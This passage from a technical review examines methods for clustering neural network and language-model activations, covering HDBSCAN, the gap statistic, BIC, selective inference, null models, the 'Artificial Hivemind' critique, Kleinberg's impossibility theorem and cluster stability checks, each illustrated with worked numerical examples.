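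Single linkage probably put nearly all the pictures into one group. One group of 197 pictures and three pictures on their own would have a purity of 53/200, or 0.265, almost exactly the reported values. Random groups of equal size would score about 0.05 higher, so around half of single linkage's deficit against k-means could come from group sizes alone. The AMI would correct for this.

### HDBSCAN and noise points

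HDBSCAN, which left all the raw activations unassigned in the study of radio signals by Tuononen and colleagues, looks for dense regions and labels everything outside them as noise. It works as follows:

1. For each item, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones.
2. Replace the distance between every two items a and b with

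   d′(a,b) = max( core(a), core(b), ‖a − b‖ )

3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances. An item in a sparse region is now far from everything, so a few stray items can no longer easily connect two dense groups.
4. Follow the tree down from the top. Where a branch divides, treat the two parts as new clusters only if both contain a minimum number of items. If one part is too small, its items drop out and the rest continues as the same cluster.
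5. Keep the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, without letting any two overlap. Items that belong to none of them are noise.

With HDBSCAN, the researcher sets m and the minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. Suppose a seventh point at 20 is added to the earlier six points on a line (0, 2, 4.1, 6.3, 9 and 9.2). With k = 2, the best k-means solution puts the new point in one cluster and the other six in the second. With m = 1 and a minimum size of two, HDBSCAN labels the new point as noise and splits the rest at the widest remaining gap, into ABCD (0 to 6.3) and EF (9 and 9.2).

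Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried k-means and HDBSCAN on the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model. The model had to move through a small maze drawn in text, picking up a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. Before each move it wrote its reasoning, which Okcu and colleagues split into 153,622 sentences. They averaged the layer 15 activations over each sentence and sampled 25,000 of the resulting vectors. They then reduced these from 2,880 to 100 dimensions with PCA, which kept 78 per cent of the variance, and scaled them to length 1.

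K-means placed every sentence in one of 12 clusters. HDBSCAN produced clusters with better local separation but labelled 77.1 per cent of the sentences as noise. So if HDBSCAN identifies the dense regions correctly, most members of the k-means clusters are there only because k-means assigns every sentence to a cluster.

The 77.1 per cent figure does not measure how much of the data has no structure. A larger m or minimum cluster size can make HDBSCAN label small clusters as noise, and Okcu and colleagues do not report their settings. Density is also hard to estimate in 100 dimensions, because most points are far from even their nearest neighbours, so HDBSCAN can miss broad, loose groups that k-means finds. The contrast is still good evidence that the activations do not form 12 compact groups with empty space between them.

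Okcu and colleagues kept k-means because they wanted a label for every sentence. They were studying how the reasoning changes around the point where the model settles on a move. A cluster can be useful for this without being a natural group, as age brackets are in a survey. One cluster contained 14.0 per cent of the sentences at which the model settled, compared with 5.9 per cent of sentences from similar positions in the same reasoning. This difference is real wherever the borders of the cluster lie, but it does not show that the network has a separate "settling" state.

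The normalised mutual information between the clusters and independent labels for each sentence's role, such as reading the maze or working out a move, was only 0.131. This score is similar to the AMI but is not corrected for chance. The researchers therefore referred to the clusters by number and did not treat them as categories of meaning.

### Alignment and coverage

The most direct comparison on language models is *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (2023). Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani wanted to replace the Ward clustering that Dalvi and colleagues had used on BERT with a method that needs less computation. They trained copies of BERT further on three labelling tasks: parts of speech, CCG categories (detailed grammatical types that specify what a word can combine with) and categories of meaning. Then they divided the last layer's activations into 600 clusters and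 compared the clusters with the labels.

They used two scores. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95 per cent of the words have the same label. Coverage is the share of labels for which at least one such cluster exists. Their overall score is the average of the two:

λ = ½ × (aligned clusters / all clusters) + ½ × (covered labels / all labels)

Alignment and coverage reveal different failures. An algorithm whose 600 clusters each contained only plural nouns would score 100 per cent on alignment but very low on coverage. The next table compares both algorithms on the same 222,000 to 245,000 words.

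| Labels | Alignment, Ward | Alignment, k-means | Coverage, Ward | Coverage, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| CCG categories | 67.2% | 70.5% | 22.6% | 23.6% |
| Meaning | 46.8% | 58.8% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

K-means matches or beats Ward on every measure. The choice of algorithm matters here, since switching from Ward to k-means raises alignment by 12 percentage points on two of the three tasks.

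Hawasly and colleagues also tested the Leaders algorithm, which shrinks the data before Ward clustering. It goes through the items once, in any order. An item within a set distance of an earlier one joins that item's group, and each group is then replaced by its centroid. The result depends on the order of the items and the distance chosen. The data for the table's comparison were already small enough, so Leaders gave the same result as Ward alone.

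The differences grew when each algorithm used as much data as 500 gigabytes of memory allowed. For parts of speech, Ward could still handle only 245,000 words, which took 450 gigabytes. K-means handled all 906,000 words in under 14 gigabytes, reaching an alignment of 68.3 per cent and a coverage of 75.5 per cent. On the same words, Leaders reached an alignment of 62.0 per cent and a coverage of 71.1 per cent.

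Switching to k-means on the same words accounts for about 12 points of the rise in alignment from 47.8 to 68.3 per cent, and the extra words account for about 8. The entire rise in coverage comes from the extra words. The ranking of the algorithms also varied. On CCG categories, Leaders aligned better than k-means in layers 10 and 11 but worse in layer 12. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, the two were almost equal on parts of speech, at 56.5 and 56.3 per cent.

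Two features of the test may have helped k-means. First, alignment counts every cluster equally, however many words it contains. Suppose an algorithm divides 1,000 words into nine pure clusters of ten and one mixed cluster of 910. Its alignment is 90 per cent, although only 9 per cent of the words are in a pure cluster. Another algorithm that makes ten clusters of 100, five of them pure, has an alignment of 50 per cent, with half of the words in pure clusters. In the study, Ward produced more small clusters than k-means and a few much larger ones, with a median of 275 words against 319. Second, Hawasly and colleagues considered only clusters with more than five different words, so an algorithm that makes many tiny clusters may have scored lower because of them, however pure they were.

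The other is the choice of network. Hawasly and colleagues confirmed that further training on a set of labels pulls the last layer's activations towards those labels, which gave them a reference that the activations could be expected to match. But such training also tends to gather the members of a class into a compact group, the kind k-means finds best, so the ranking may not carry over to networks without that training. When they later applied k-means to Llama-2, a general-purpose language model from 2023, only 27.5 per cent of the clusters in layer 20 aligned with a part of speech.

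### When the yardstick picks the winner

Some scores favour one algorithm by construction. Okcu and colleagues justified k-means partly by its high Calinski–Harabasz score, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. For n items in k clusters,

CH = (B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k))

Here W is φ, the quantity that k-means minimises. B is the sum of squared distances from the centroids to the overall average, with each centroid counted once for every member of its cluster. B and W always add up to the φ of a single cluster containing all the data, so for a fixed k, lowering φ raises CH. A k-means run that reaches the lowest possible φ therefore scores at least as high on CH as a tree with the same number of clusters, whether or not the data contain any groups.

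On the six points, the best k-means split, ABC and DEF, has a CH of 16.5, while the single-linkage split at the widest gap, ABCD and EF, has only 8.7. Choosing between the two algorithms by CH would therefore favour k-means, even though single linkage is the one that cut at the gap. Okcu and colleagues also mention "complete coverage" of the sentences as an advantage of k-means, but k-means has that on any data.

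A list of desirable properties, like a score, can favour one algorithm over others. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) used k-means to explain graph neural networks, which process nodes connected by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. They clustered the activations of the last layer in which nodes exchange information with their neighbours. They also benchmarked other designs, but the reasons they give for k-means are that it minimises the variance within clusters, lets the user choose k, runs quickly and copes with data on several scales. The first reason just restates what k-means does. Letting the user choose k is convenient in a tool that people explore by hand, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the data to determine the number of groups.

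Magister and colleagues' results also show that two reasonable scores can favour different numbers of clusters. One of their test graphs had 700 nodes, 400 of which formed 80 "houses" of five nodes each. They measured completeness as the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted a node's class from its cluster alone. They defined purity differently from the usual score, as the number of changes needed to turn one cluster member's surroundings into another's, so 0 is best. When they showed each node's surroundings out to two links, going from five clusters to ten improved completeness from 0.810 to 0.964 but worsened purity from 1.0 to 3.375. They preferred ten, which suits a tool meant to account for the network's predictions, but the activations alone don't determine which number is better.

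In another of their graphs, completeness was only 0.678, although the network was right 99 per cent of the time. They explain that the nodes outside the houses, which make up two large classes, took up many of the clusters. This is the same weakness k-means had with a common and a rare category on a line, and here it probably affected a real network.

### Agreement on individual items

These comparisons rate each algorithm separately, against labels, experts or an index. None gives the ARI between the k-means clusters and the Ward clusters of the same activations, though it would be easy to calculate from the two lists of cluster assignments the researchers already had. Without it, a reader can't tell whether Ward and k-means found the same groups in the Danish statements or in the pictures, or only scored equally well.

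The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and Kornblith's training runs, all clustered with Ward linkage, which scored alike but grouped individual images differently. The main exception was the last few layers of the network trained on mixed classes, where AMI with the true subclasses and agreement between runs both rose. This fits the arithmetic of the 20 statements. The clusters differed because the networks differed, so the results don't show how much k-means and Ward results would differ on a single network. They do show that clusterings of real activations, like those in constructed examples, can score alike and still differ.

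An ARI between two algorithms also needs a baseline, because k-means can produce different clusters when it starts from different centroids, as Nair and Oh found with GPT-2's vocabulary. If two runs of k-means have an ARI of 0.6 with each other and also 0.6 with Ward, switching to Ward changes the clusters no more than a new random start does. If the two runs have an ARI of 0.95 with each other but only 0.6 with Ward, the difference comes from the algorithm.

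Noise points make the comparison harder. If HDBSCAN left 77.1 per cent of the sentences as noise and sorted the rest into exactly the same 12 equal-sized groups as k-means, the ARI between the algorithms would depend on how the researcher treated the noise. It would be about 0.01 with the noise as a thirteenth cluster, about 0.09 with each noise point as its own cluster, and 1 with the noise left out. The last figure measures how well the algorithms agree on the dense regions, but it is only informative alongside the share of items left out. Rystrøm and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they dropped the statements that experts had not grouped with any others.

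As with repeated runs of k-means, a low ARI can mean that one algorithm splits or merges whole groups found by the other, or that the two disagree about a few items near every border. A table of how many items each Ward cluster shares with each k-means cluster would distinguish these cases. For labelled data, it would also help to list which labels each algorithm recovers. Hawasly and colleagues report a coverage of 60.0 per cent for parts of speech with both Ward and k-means. Their percentages fit a set of 45 tags, so each algorithm would have recovered 27, but as few as nine of those could be the same tags.

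## How many clusters there are, and whether there are any

Some rules for choosing the number of clusters, k, from the data always give at least two. To find out whether activations have any groups at all, a researcher needs a rule that can return one cluster, or a comparison with data known to have no groups.

### The elbow and the silhouette

φ, the sum of squared distances that k-means minimises, falls as k rises, so researchers often plot φ against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which the curve flattens. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call it statistical folklore that the elbow marks the right number of clusters. The curve also has an elbow when the data have no groups. The table gives φ for the best k clusters as a share of φ for a single cluster, for a very large number of points.

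| k | Points following one bell curve | Points spread evenly along a line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 8% | 4% |

Both curves drop steeply until k is 2 or 3 and then flatten, although neither data set has groups. The elbow also can't fall at k = 1, because a bend needs a value on either side and there is no k = 0.

Another common rule is to choose the k with the highest average silhouette. The silhouette compares each point's own cluster with another cluster, so it is undefined when there is only one. The Calinski–Harabasz score has the same limit because its formula divides by k − 1. The lowest k the silhouette rule can choose is therefore 2, which is where researchers have found a peak in emotion data from language models. The peak may also be slight. For the six points used earlier, the best division into two clusters has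 an average silhouette of 0.58, and the best division into three has 0.57.

In *Characterization of Visual Object Representations in Rat Primary Visual Cortex*, Vascon, Parin and colleagues (2018) applied the rule to the responses of 177 recorded units (single neurons or small groups of them) in rats shown 1,440 pictures. They used four algorithms to cluster the pictures by these responses. Choosing the settings with the highest silhouette gave two clusters every time, with average silhouettes between 0.39 and 0.57. But when an algorithm put everything into one cluster, they rejected this as "unwanted" and took the best solution with at least two sizeable clusters. The agreement between the four algorithms is therefore not evidence against a single group.

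The responses did reflect how bright the pictures were. When Vascon and colleagues chose settings to match a division into dark and bright pictures, the ARI was between 0.42 and 0.68. However, the brightness values had a single peak, and the researchers had set the border between dark and bright by hand, where the neural responses seemed to separate, so the agreement was partly built in. The pictures also appeared at three distinct positions on the screen, but no clustering matched these with an ARI above 0.23. A linear classifier still identified the position 91 per cent of the time, so the responses contained this information without forming clear clusters by position.

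### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing φ with its value on artificial data that have no clusters. Their gap statistic works with any clustering algorithm:

Gap(k) = E\*[ln φₖ] − ln φₖ

Here φₖ is the value of φ for k clusters, and E\* is the average over B artificial data sets clustered in the same way. A large gap means that the real data form tighter clusters than the artificial data do. If sdₖ is the standard deviation of ln φₖ across the artificial data sets, the rule picks the smallest k for which

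Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − sₖ₊₁, where sₖ = sdₖ √(1 + 1/B)

This rule can return one cluster, because φ is defined at k = 1. In one dimension, the artificial points are spread evenly over the range of the real ones, so we can apply the rule to the bell curve using the table above. Moving from one cluster to two lowers ln φ by 1.01 for the bell curve and by 1.39 for the even spread. Gap(2) is therefore 0.37 lower than Gap(1), and the rule correctly returns one cluster.

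In more dimensions, the result depends on where the artificial points go. *The gap statistic*, a blog post by vsoch, describes the two options from the original paper. One spreads the points evenly over the range of each coordinate. The other does the same after rotating the data to line up with their main directions of variation, then rotates the artificial points back. *clusGap*, the R Documentation manual page for a widely used program, lists the choice as a setting, so two researchers who both report a gap statistic may have compared their data with different kinds of artificial points.

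The choice matters when coordinates are correlated, as they usually are in activations. Suppose the points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square. Splitting them into two halves lowers φ to 25 per cent. The first option fills the square with artificial points, and splitting those in half lowers φ only to 62.5 per cent. Gap(2) is then 0.92 higher than Gap(1), so the rule gives at least two clusters even though the points form a continuum. The second option puts the artificial points along the diagonal too, and the difference between Gap(1) and Gap(2) disappears.

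### BIC and other ways to count clusters

Researchers who fit a Gaussian mixture, with its k bell-shaped groups, often choose k with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances how well the model fits against how complicated it is:

BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

Here N is the number of items, p is the number of values estimated in fitting the model, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. Like the gap statistic, BIC can return one cluster, since a mixture can have a single group.

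But BIC counts the bell curves needed to describe the data, and one group may need several if its shape isn't a bell. In one dimension, each extra curve adds three values to estimate: an average, a variance and a share of the items. Suppose the data form one slightly lopsided group, and a second curve raises ln L by 0.02 per item. With 100 items, the fit term improves by 2 × 100 × 0.02 = 4, less than the added penalty of 3 ln 100 = 13.8, so BIC selects one curve. With 10,000 items and the same lopsided shape, the improvement is 400 and the added penalty only 27.6, so BIC selects at least two.

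The number of groups found also depends on the shapes the model allows. A bell-shaped group in 2,000 dimensions needs about two million values to describe its shape in full, so researchers often allow only round groups. Choosing the number of groups by BIC may then produce several round groups that together cover one long one.

Other methods look for clusters one at a time. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they estimated how each attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens) would respond if the training data contained more of that example. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours, using these estimates rather than activations. They then searched for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links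 that lead outside it.

A set of points can have low conductance without a gap around it. Suppose evenly spaced points on a line are each linked to the two nearest points on either side. A stretch of 100 points has 400 link ends, and only six links leave it, so its conductance is 0.015, even though its borders could be anywhere. In many dimensions a set has far more border, so such low values are harder to reach by accident. The count of 510 would still be easier to interpret alongside a count from similar data without clusters. Gordon and colleagues also report that half of their clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in a larger Pythia model, which is a different kind of support.

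### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

A researcher who has found two clusters may want to check that they differ significantly. The obvious test fails badly. Suppose 100 points follow a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and k-means with k = 2 cuts them in the middle. The halves have averages of about −0.80 and 0.80. The variance within each half is 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.60. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its expected sampling error:

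t = (0.80 + 0.80) / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

If someone had formed the groups without seeing the values, t would exceed 2 in either direction only about 5 per cent of the time and practically never reach 13. But k-means puts the high values in one group and the low values in the other, so cutting any bell curve in the middle will give a t of about 13.

High accuracy from a linear probe trained on k-means labels is weak evidence that the activations form separate groups. K-means divides the activation space with flat boundaries, so a linear probe can learn the labels even when there are no gaps between the clusters.

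*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) uses average linkage to demonstrate the problem. Gao and colleagues drew 100 points from one two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, cut the tree into three clusters and tested whether two of them had the same average. Over 2,000 such data sets, the standard test found differences far too often. They also showed that splitting the data does not help. If k-means uses half of the points to find the border and a researcher then assigns fresh points to the two sides, the fresh points' own values still decide their groups. With 50 fresh points from the bell curve above, t is still about 9.

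### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to change what the observed difference is compared with. The ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference this large if the true averages are equal. The selective p-value asks for the same probability, but only among data sets for which the algorithm would have produced these two clusters:

p = P( ‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖ at least as large as observed | the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2 )

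To make this computable, they hold everything about the data fixed except the distance between the two averages. They then work out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same clusters if the clusters were moved closer together or further apart along the line between those averages. In one of their examples, the averages are 4 apart, and the algorithm would return the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

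On the bell curve, the averages of the two halves are 1.60 apart. If the points closest to the middle lie at −0.02 and 0.02, they cross the border once the halves move closer by more than 0.04, so k-means returns the same halves only at distances above about 1.56. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 1.60, given that it is above 1.56. This is about 0.2, which is unremarkable. If the closest points were at −0.5 and 0.5 and the averages were unchanged, the halves could move closer by a full 1.0, and the p-value would be below one in a trillion. The test therefore accounts for how easily the clusters would have come out differently.

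For squared Euclidean distances, Gao and colleagues give efficient calculations for single, average and Ward linkage, but complete linkage needs a simulation. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means. Their test requires the imagined data to produce the same assignments at every step of Lloyd's algorithm, because the same final clusters can arise in too many ways to check. The extra conditions keep the test valid but can make it less likely to detect a real difference.

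Later work covers tests on one coordinate at a time (*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, 2023), data with unknown variance (*Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance*, 2023), and several pairs of clusters (*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, 2024).

Activations fit the test's assumptions poorly. The basic version treats each item as a true value plus bell-shaped noise that is independent between items and equally large in every coordinate. Gao and colleagues also allow noise that varies between coordinates, if the researcher knows its pattern. But tokens from the same text are not independent. It is also unclear what the noise would be, because a trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same input.

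Even when its assumptions hold, the test is for a difference between two clusters' true averages, not for a gap between the clusters. If the true values change gradually with sentence length, short and long sentences have different averages, and a test with enough data will detect the difference. A small selective p-value therefore suggests that the algorithm did more than divide up noise, but it may have divided up a continuum.

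### SigClust and null models

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues published in 2008, tests whether the data as a whole could come from one bell-shaped distribution. It splits the data into two clusters with k-means and calculates the share of the total variance that remains within them. It then does the same with many artificial data sets drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with similar variances. If the share is lower for the real data than for almost all the artificial data sets, the test rejects the single distribution.

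The share is about 0.36 for both the 100 points on the bell curve and the artificial data, so SigClust gives the right answer where the t-test failed. Two equally large groups, each with a variance of 1, whose averages are 6 apart would give a share of 0.10, which is far too low for one bell curve.

However, rejecting a single bell-shaped distribution does not establish that there are two groups. Points spread evenly along a line give a share of 0.25. In samples of 100 from a bell curve, the share typically varies by only about 0.03, so SigClust would usually reject the bell curve for evenly spread points, even though they have no gap between groups. Curved data cause the same error. Points spread evenly around a circle give a share of 0.59, while a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in both directions gives 0.68. With enough points, SigClust would reject the bell shape here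 too, even though a circle has no natural place to cut.

Researchers who cluster activations can run a similar test with any score:

1. Choose the score, such as the highest average silhouette for any k from 2 to 20.
2. Generate 999 artificial data sets from a null model.
3. Prepare and cluster each of them exactly like the real data, including any search for the best layer or number of clusters.
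4. Count the artificial data sets that score at least as high as the real data, add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

The third step is easy to neglect. Centring followed by length normalisation can turn a continuum into two groups, so a comparison is fair only if the artificial data are centred and normalised in the same way.

What the test can show depends mostly on the null model. A covariance-matched null draws points from a bell-shaped distribution with the average x̄ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, where Σ records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together:

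x\* = x̄ + Lz, with LLᵀ = Σ

Here z is a list of independent random values from a standard bell curve. This null reproduces the large shared component of the activations and their main directions of variation, but not extreme values. If one token in each text has a massive activation, the artificial data spread its variance over all the tokens, so the real data will look strongly clustered by comparison. Σ is also hard to estimate from few items. Elman's 29 averaged word vectors had 150 coordinates each, but 29 items can vary in at most 28 directions.

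Shuffling the coordinates has the opposite strengths. The researcher shuffles each column of the table separately, which keeps the extreme values but destroys the relations between coordinates, so a diagonal line becomes a filled square. Almost any real activations would differ significantly from the shuffled data, whether or not they contain clusters.

Shuffling after PCA keeps the variances, the correlations and the distribution of values along each principal component. But if two real groups lie apart along the first component, the shuffled data contain the same gap, and the test may miss the groups. Shuffling also fails to reproduce curves. The null model therefore has to include all the structure in the data except what the researcher would count as a cluster. For activations that might lie along a curve, this means fitting a curve first and generating artificial points around it.

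### Cell categories and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists face a similar question when they cluster neurons rather than inputs. The neurons might form distinct categories, with some responding only to a sound and others only to an animal's decision. Or each neuron might respond to its own arbitrary combination of the two, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. K-means would divide the neurons into groups either way.

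In 2014, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland introduced PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity), a test of whether neurons form categories. They describe each neuron by a vector of its response properties and measure the angles between that vector and those of the most similar neurons. If there are categories, these angles should be smaller than in a simulated population whose vectors point in random directions. In the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions about sights and sounds, the angles were about as large as expected by chance, so the researchers concluded that these neurons did not form categories.

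PAIRS uses a round distribution for the simulated neurons, which is often too simple. Suppose the neurons' responses to sounds vary three times as much in strength as their responses to decisions, and there are no categories. Half of the vectors will then lie within 18 degrees of the sound axis, compared with a fifth in a round distribution. This makes the angles between neighbouring vectors smaller, so PAIRS may report categories that don't exist. Its successor, elliptical PAIRS or ePAIRS, solves this by giving the simulated neurons the same covariance as the real ones. Hirokawa and colleagues used ePAIRS in 2019 and found categories in another part of the rat brain, the orbitofrontal cortex.

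Researchers can apply ePAIRS to the units of an artificial network, but it shares the weakness of other covariance-matched tests. Suppose each unit's sensitivities to two variables are independent and each follows a Laplace distribution, so that values are usually small and occasionally large. There will be twice as many units per degree close to either axis as halfway between the axes. With enough units, ePAIRS will detect this as a departure from chance, although the density changes smoothly and no border separates one type of unit from another.

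### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, which they called an "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted the responses to vectors with a text embedding model, plotted them in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one of time as a river and the other of time as a weaver.

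Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. They chose the number of clusters with a mixture model and BIC, with HDBSCAN, and with the eigengap method, which links similar responses and derives the number of groups from the pattern of links. They also analysed data shared by Jiang and colleagues, which contained 2,150 responses about time from 43 other models.

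| Method | New responses, 750 per topic | Shared responses, all 2,150 | Shared responses, samples of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Eigengap | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

At its main settings, every method found more than two clusters on every new topic and in the full set of shared responses. But the number varied greatly with the method and its settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 50, its median count across topics fell from 32.5 to 4. On the full set of shared responses, coarse settings of HDBSCAN and the eigengap method gave exactly two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that BIC can divide high-dimensional data too finely. The BIC count rose from 16–18 to 42 when the sample grew from 750 to 2,150, as BIC's formula would lead one to expect, though the smaller samples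 also came from fewer models. These results are good evidence against two tight clusters, but they don't establish another number.

The content of the responses gives a clearer answer. A language model, Claude Fable 5, recorded what each response compared time to, without using the embeddings. In the new responses, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, 18.4 per cent a sculptor and 13.6 per cent a weaver (some responses contained several metaphors). In the shared responses, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river, 4.5 per cent a thief, which was the next most common comparison, and 3.3 per cent weaving. So one idea was dominant and many others were rare, which neither "two clusters" nor "42 clusters" describes well.

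Reducing this pattern to one number can hide it again. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of comparisons:

effective number = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of comparison i. Two equally common ideas would give 2. Among the new responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, but this came from rivers at 85.1 per cent and many small alternatives.

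Clusters in the embeddings may instead reflect wording or what a response says about the river. In the shared responses, the language model found 139 different statements about time as a river, such as that no moment can be kept. A separate encoder produced the embeddings, so their clusters describe how it arranges finished texts and aren't evidence about the internal activations of the models that wrote the metaphors.

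Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the baseline that made the responses look so alike. Jiang and colleagues had compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. But two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared different ideas for the same prompt, the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains against this stricter baseline.

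### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) considers methods that take a table of distances and return a partition. It proves that no such method can satisfy three conditions at once, though each seems reasonable on its own.

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are distances for which the method returns it. The blog post *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009) explains this as having no bias that rules out a particular partition.
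- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the partition does not change.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency cannot all hold. By richness, there are distances d₁ for which the method puts every item in its own cluster, and distances d₂ for which it returns some other partition. By scale invariance, d₁ can be shrunk until all its distances are smaller than the smallest in d₂, and the items remain separate. Raising each distance to its value in d₂ then increases only distances between clusters, because each item is its own cluster. By consistency, every item must still be alone, but this contradicts the different partition that the method returns for d₂.

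Common methods each violate at least one condition. Single linkage with a fixed k violates richness because it can't return partitions with any other number of clusters. If it stops merging at a fixed distance instead, it violates scale invariance because measuring the same distances in other units can change the result. Choosing k by the silhouette violates richness because it can't return a single cluster.

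Critics of the theorem mostly object to consistency. Suppose a method returns one cluster for eight points at the integers from 0 to 7. If the first four points then move very close to 3 and the other four very close to 4, no distance grows, so consistency requires the method to return one cluster again, although most people would now see two. A good method arguably ought to violate consistency in this case.

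Ben-David and Ackerman replied in 2008 that the conflict comes from requiring a method to return a single partition. They set similar conditions for a score that rates the quality of a partition, and showed that a score can satisfy them all. Another reply is to let the researcher supply k. Zadeh and Ben-David pointed out in 2009 that single linkage meets all three conditions if richness only has to cover partitions into k clusters. But single linkage is probably what put nearly all of Nguyen and Kornblith's pictures into one group, so meeting the conditions does not make a method useful on real activations. The theorem does not settle whether a particular set of activations has clear groups, which a researcher can still test against a suitable null model.

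## Whether a cluster holds up beyond the run that found it

A comparison with a null model tests a whole clustering on one set of activations. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular cluster can test it further, first by repeating the clustering on slightly different data, then by changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

### Repeating the clustering

The check that takes the least computation is to rerun the algorithm on the same vectors with new random seeds. If a k-means cluster disappears, it depended on where the centroids started. Ward linkage has no random start, so it gives the same clusters every time, and testing them requires changing the data. Researchers usually do this with a bootstrap sample, drawing N items at random with replacement from the original N, so that some items appear several times and about 37 per cent not at all.

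Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, proposed scoring each cluster separately. Each cluster A from the original run is matched with the most similar cluster B in a bootstrap sample, and their Jaccard index is calculated using only items in the sample. If A has 100 members in the sample, and B contains 90 of them and 20 other items, the index is 90/120, or 0.75. The cluster's stability is its average index over many samples, typically 100. According to R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's program, a valid, stable cluster should average at least 0.75, and a highly stable one at least 0.85. With an average between 0.6 and 0.75, there may be a pattern in the data, but it is doubtful exactly which items belong to the cluster. Clusters that average below 0.6 should not be trusted.

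Scoring each cluster's stability separately is useful because, as Hennig points out, one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. If researchers name 20 clusters out of 1,000, the average stability of all 1,000 is weak evidence of how stable those 20 are.

Tokens from the same text have similar activations. Drawing tokens individually puts some from almost every text in every sample, so the clusters look more stable than they would on new texts. Drawing whole texts avoids this.

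Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, use held-out data instead. They cluster two halves of the data separately, then assign the items in the second half to the nearest centroid from the first. Prediction strength measures how well the first half's centroids reproduce the second half's clusters:

ps(k) = minⱼ (pairs in cluster j that the first half's centroids keep together) / (all pairs in cluster j)

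Here j runs over the second half's clusters, so the worst cluster determines the score. If the first half's centroids split a cluster of ten items into eight and two, 29 of its 45 pairs (28 + 1) stay together, a share of 0.64. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest k with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9. Because ps(1) is always 1, this rule can return a single cluster.

Tibshirani and Walther applied prediction strength to gene activity from 85 breast cancer patients, using a tree modelled on an earlier study that had identified at least four classes of tumour. They built a new tree for each half of the data and cut it into two, three or four groups, which gave prediction strengths of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34. They suspected that hierarchical clustering was partly responsible for the low scores, because a tree built from the bottom up can end in quite different large groups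 when half of the items are missing. They therefore tested the tree's top division with k-means, which gave 0.59. The division was still hard to reproduce, so the choice of algorithm did not fully explain the low prediction strengths.

Consensus clustering repeats the clustering on many random subsets and records how often each pair of items falls together:

M(i,j) = (runs in which i and j share a cluster) / (runs that include both)

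Researchers plot these values as a matrix, with the items sorted so that groups that keep returning appear as solid blocks.

### Stable clusters in a continuum

Data without clusters can pass all of these checks. Suppose 10,000 items are spread uniformly at random along a line of length 1. With k = 2, k-means splits the line near the middle. In a bootstrap sample, the border typically moves by about 0.003, so only around 30 items change sides. The average Jaccard index is above 0.99, prediction strength is about 0.98, and nearly every value in the consensus matrix is close to 0 or 1.

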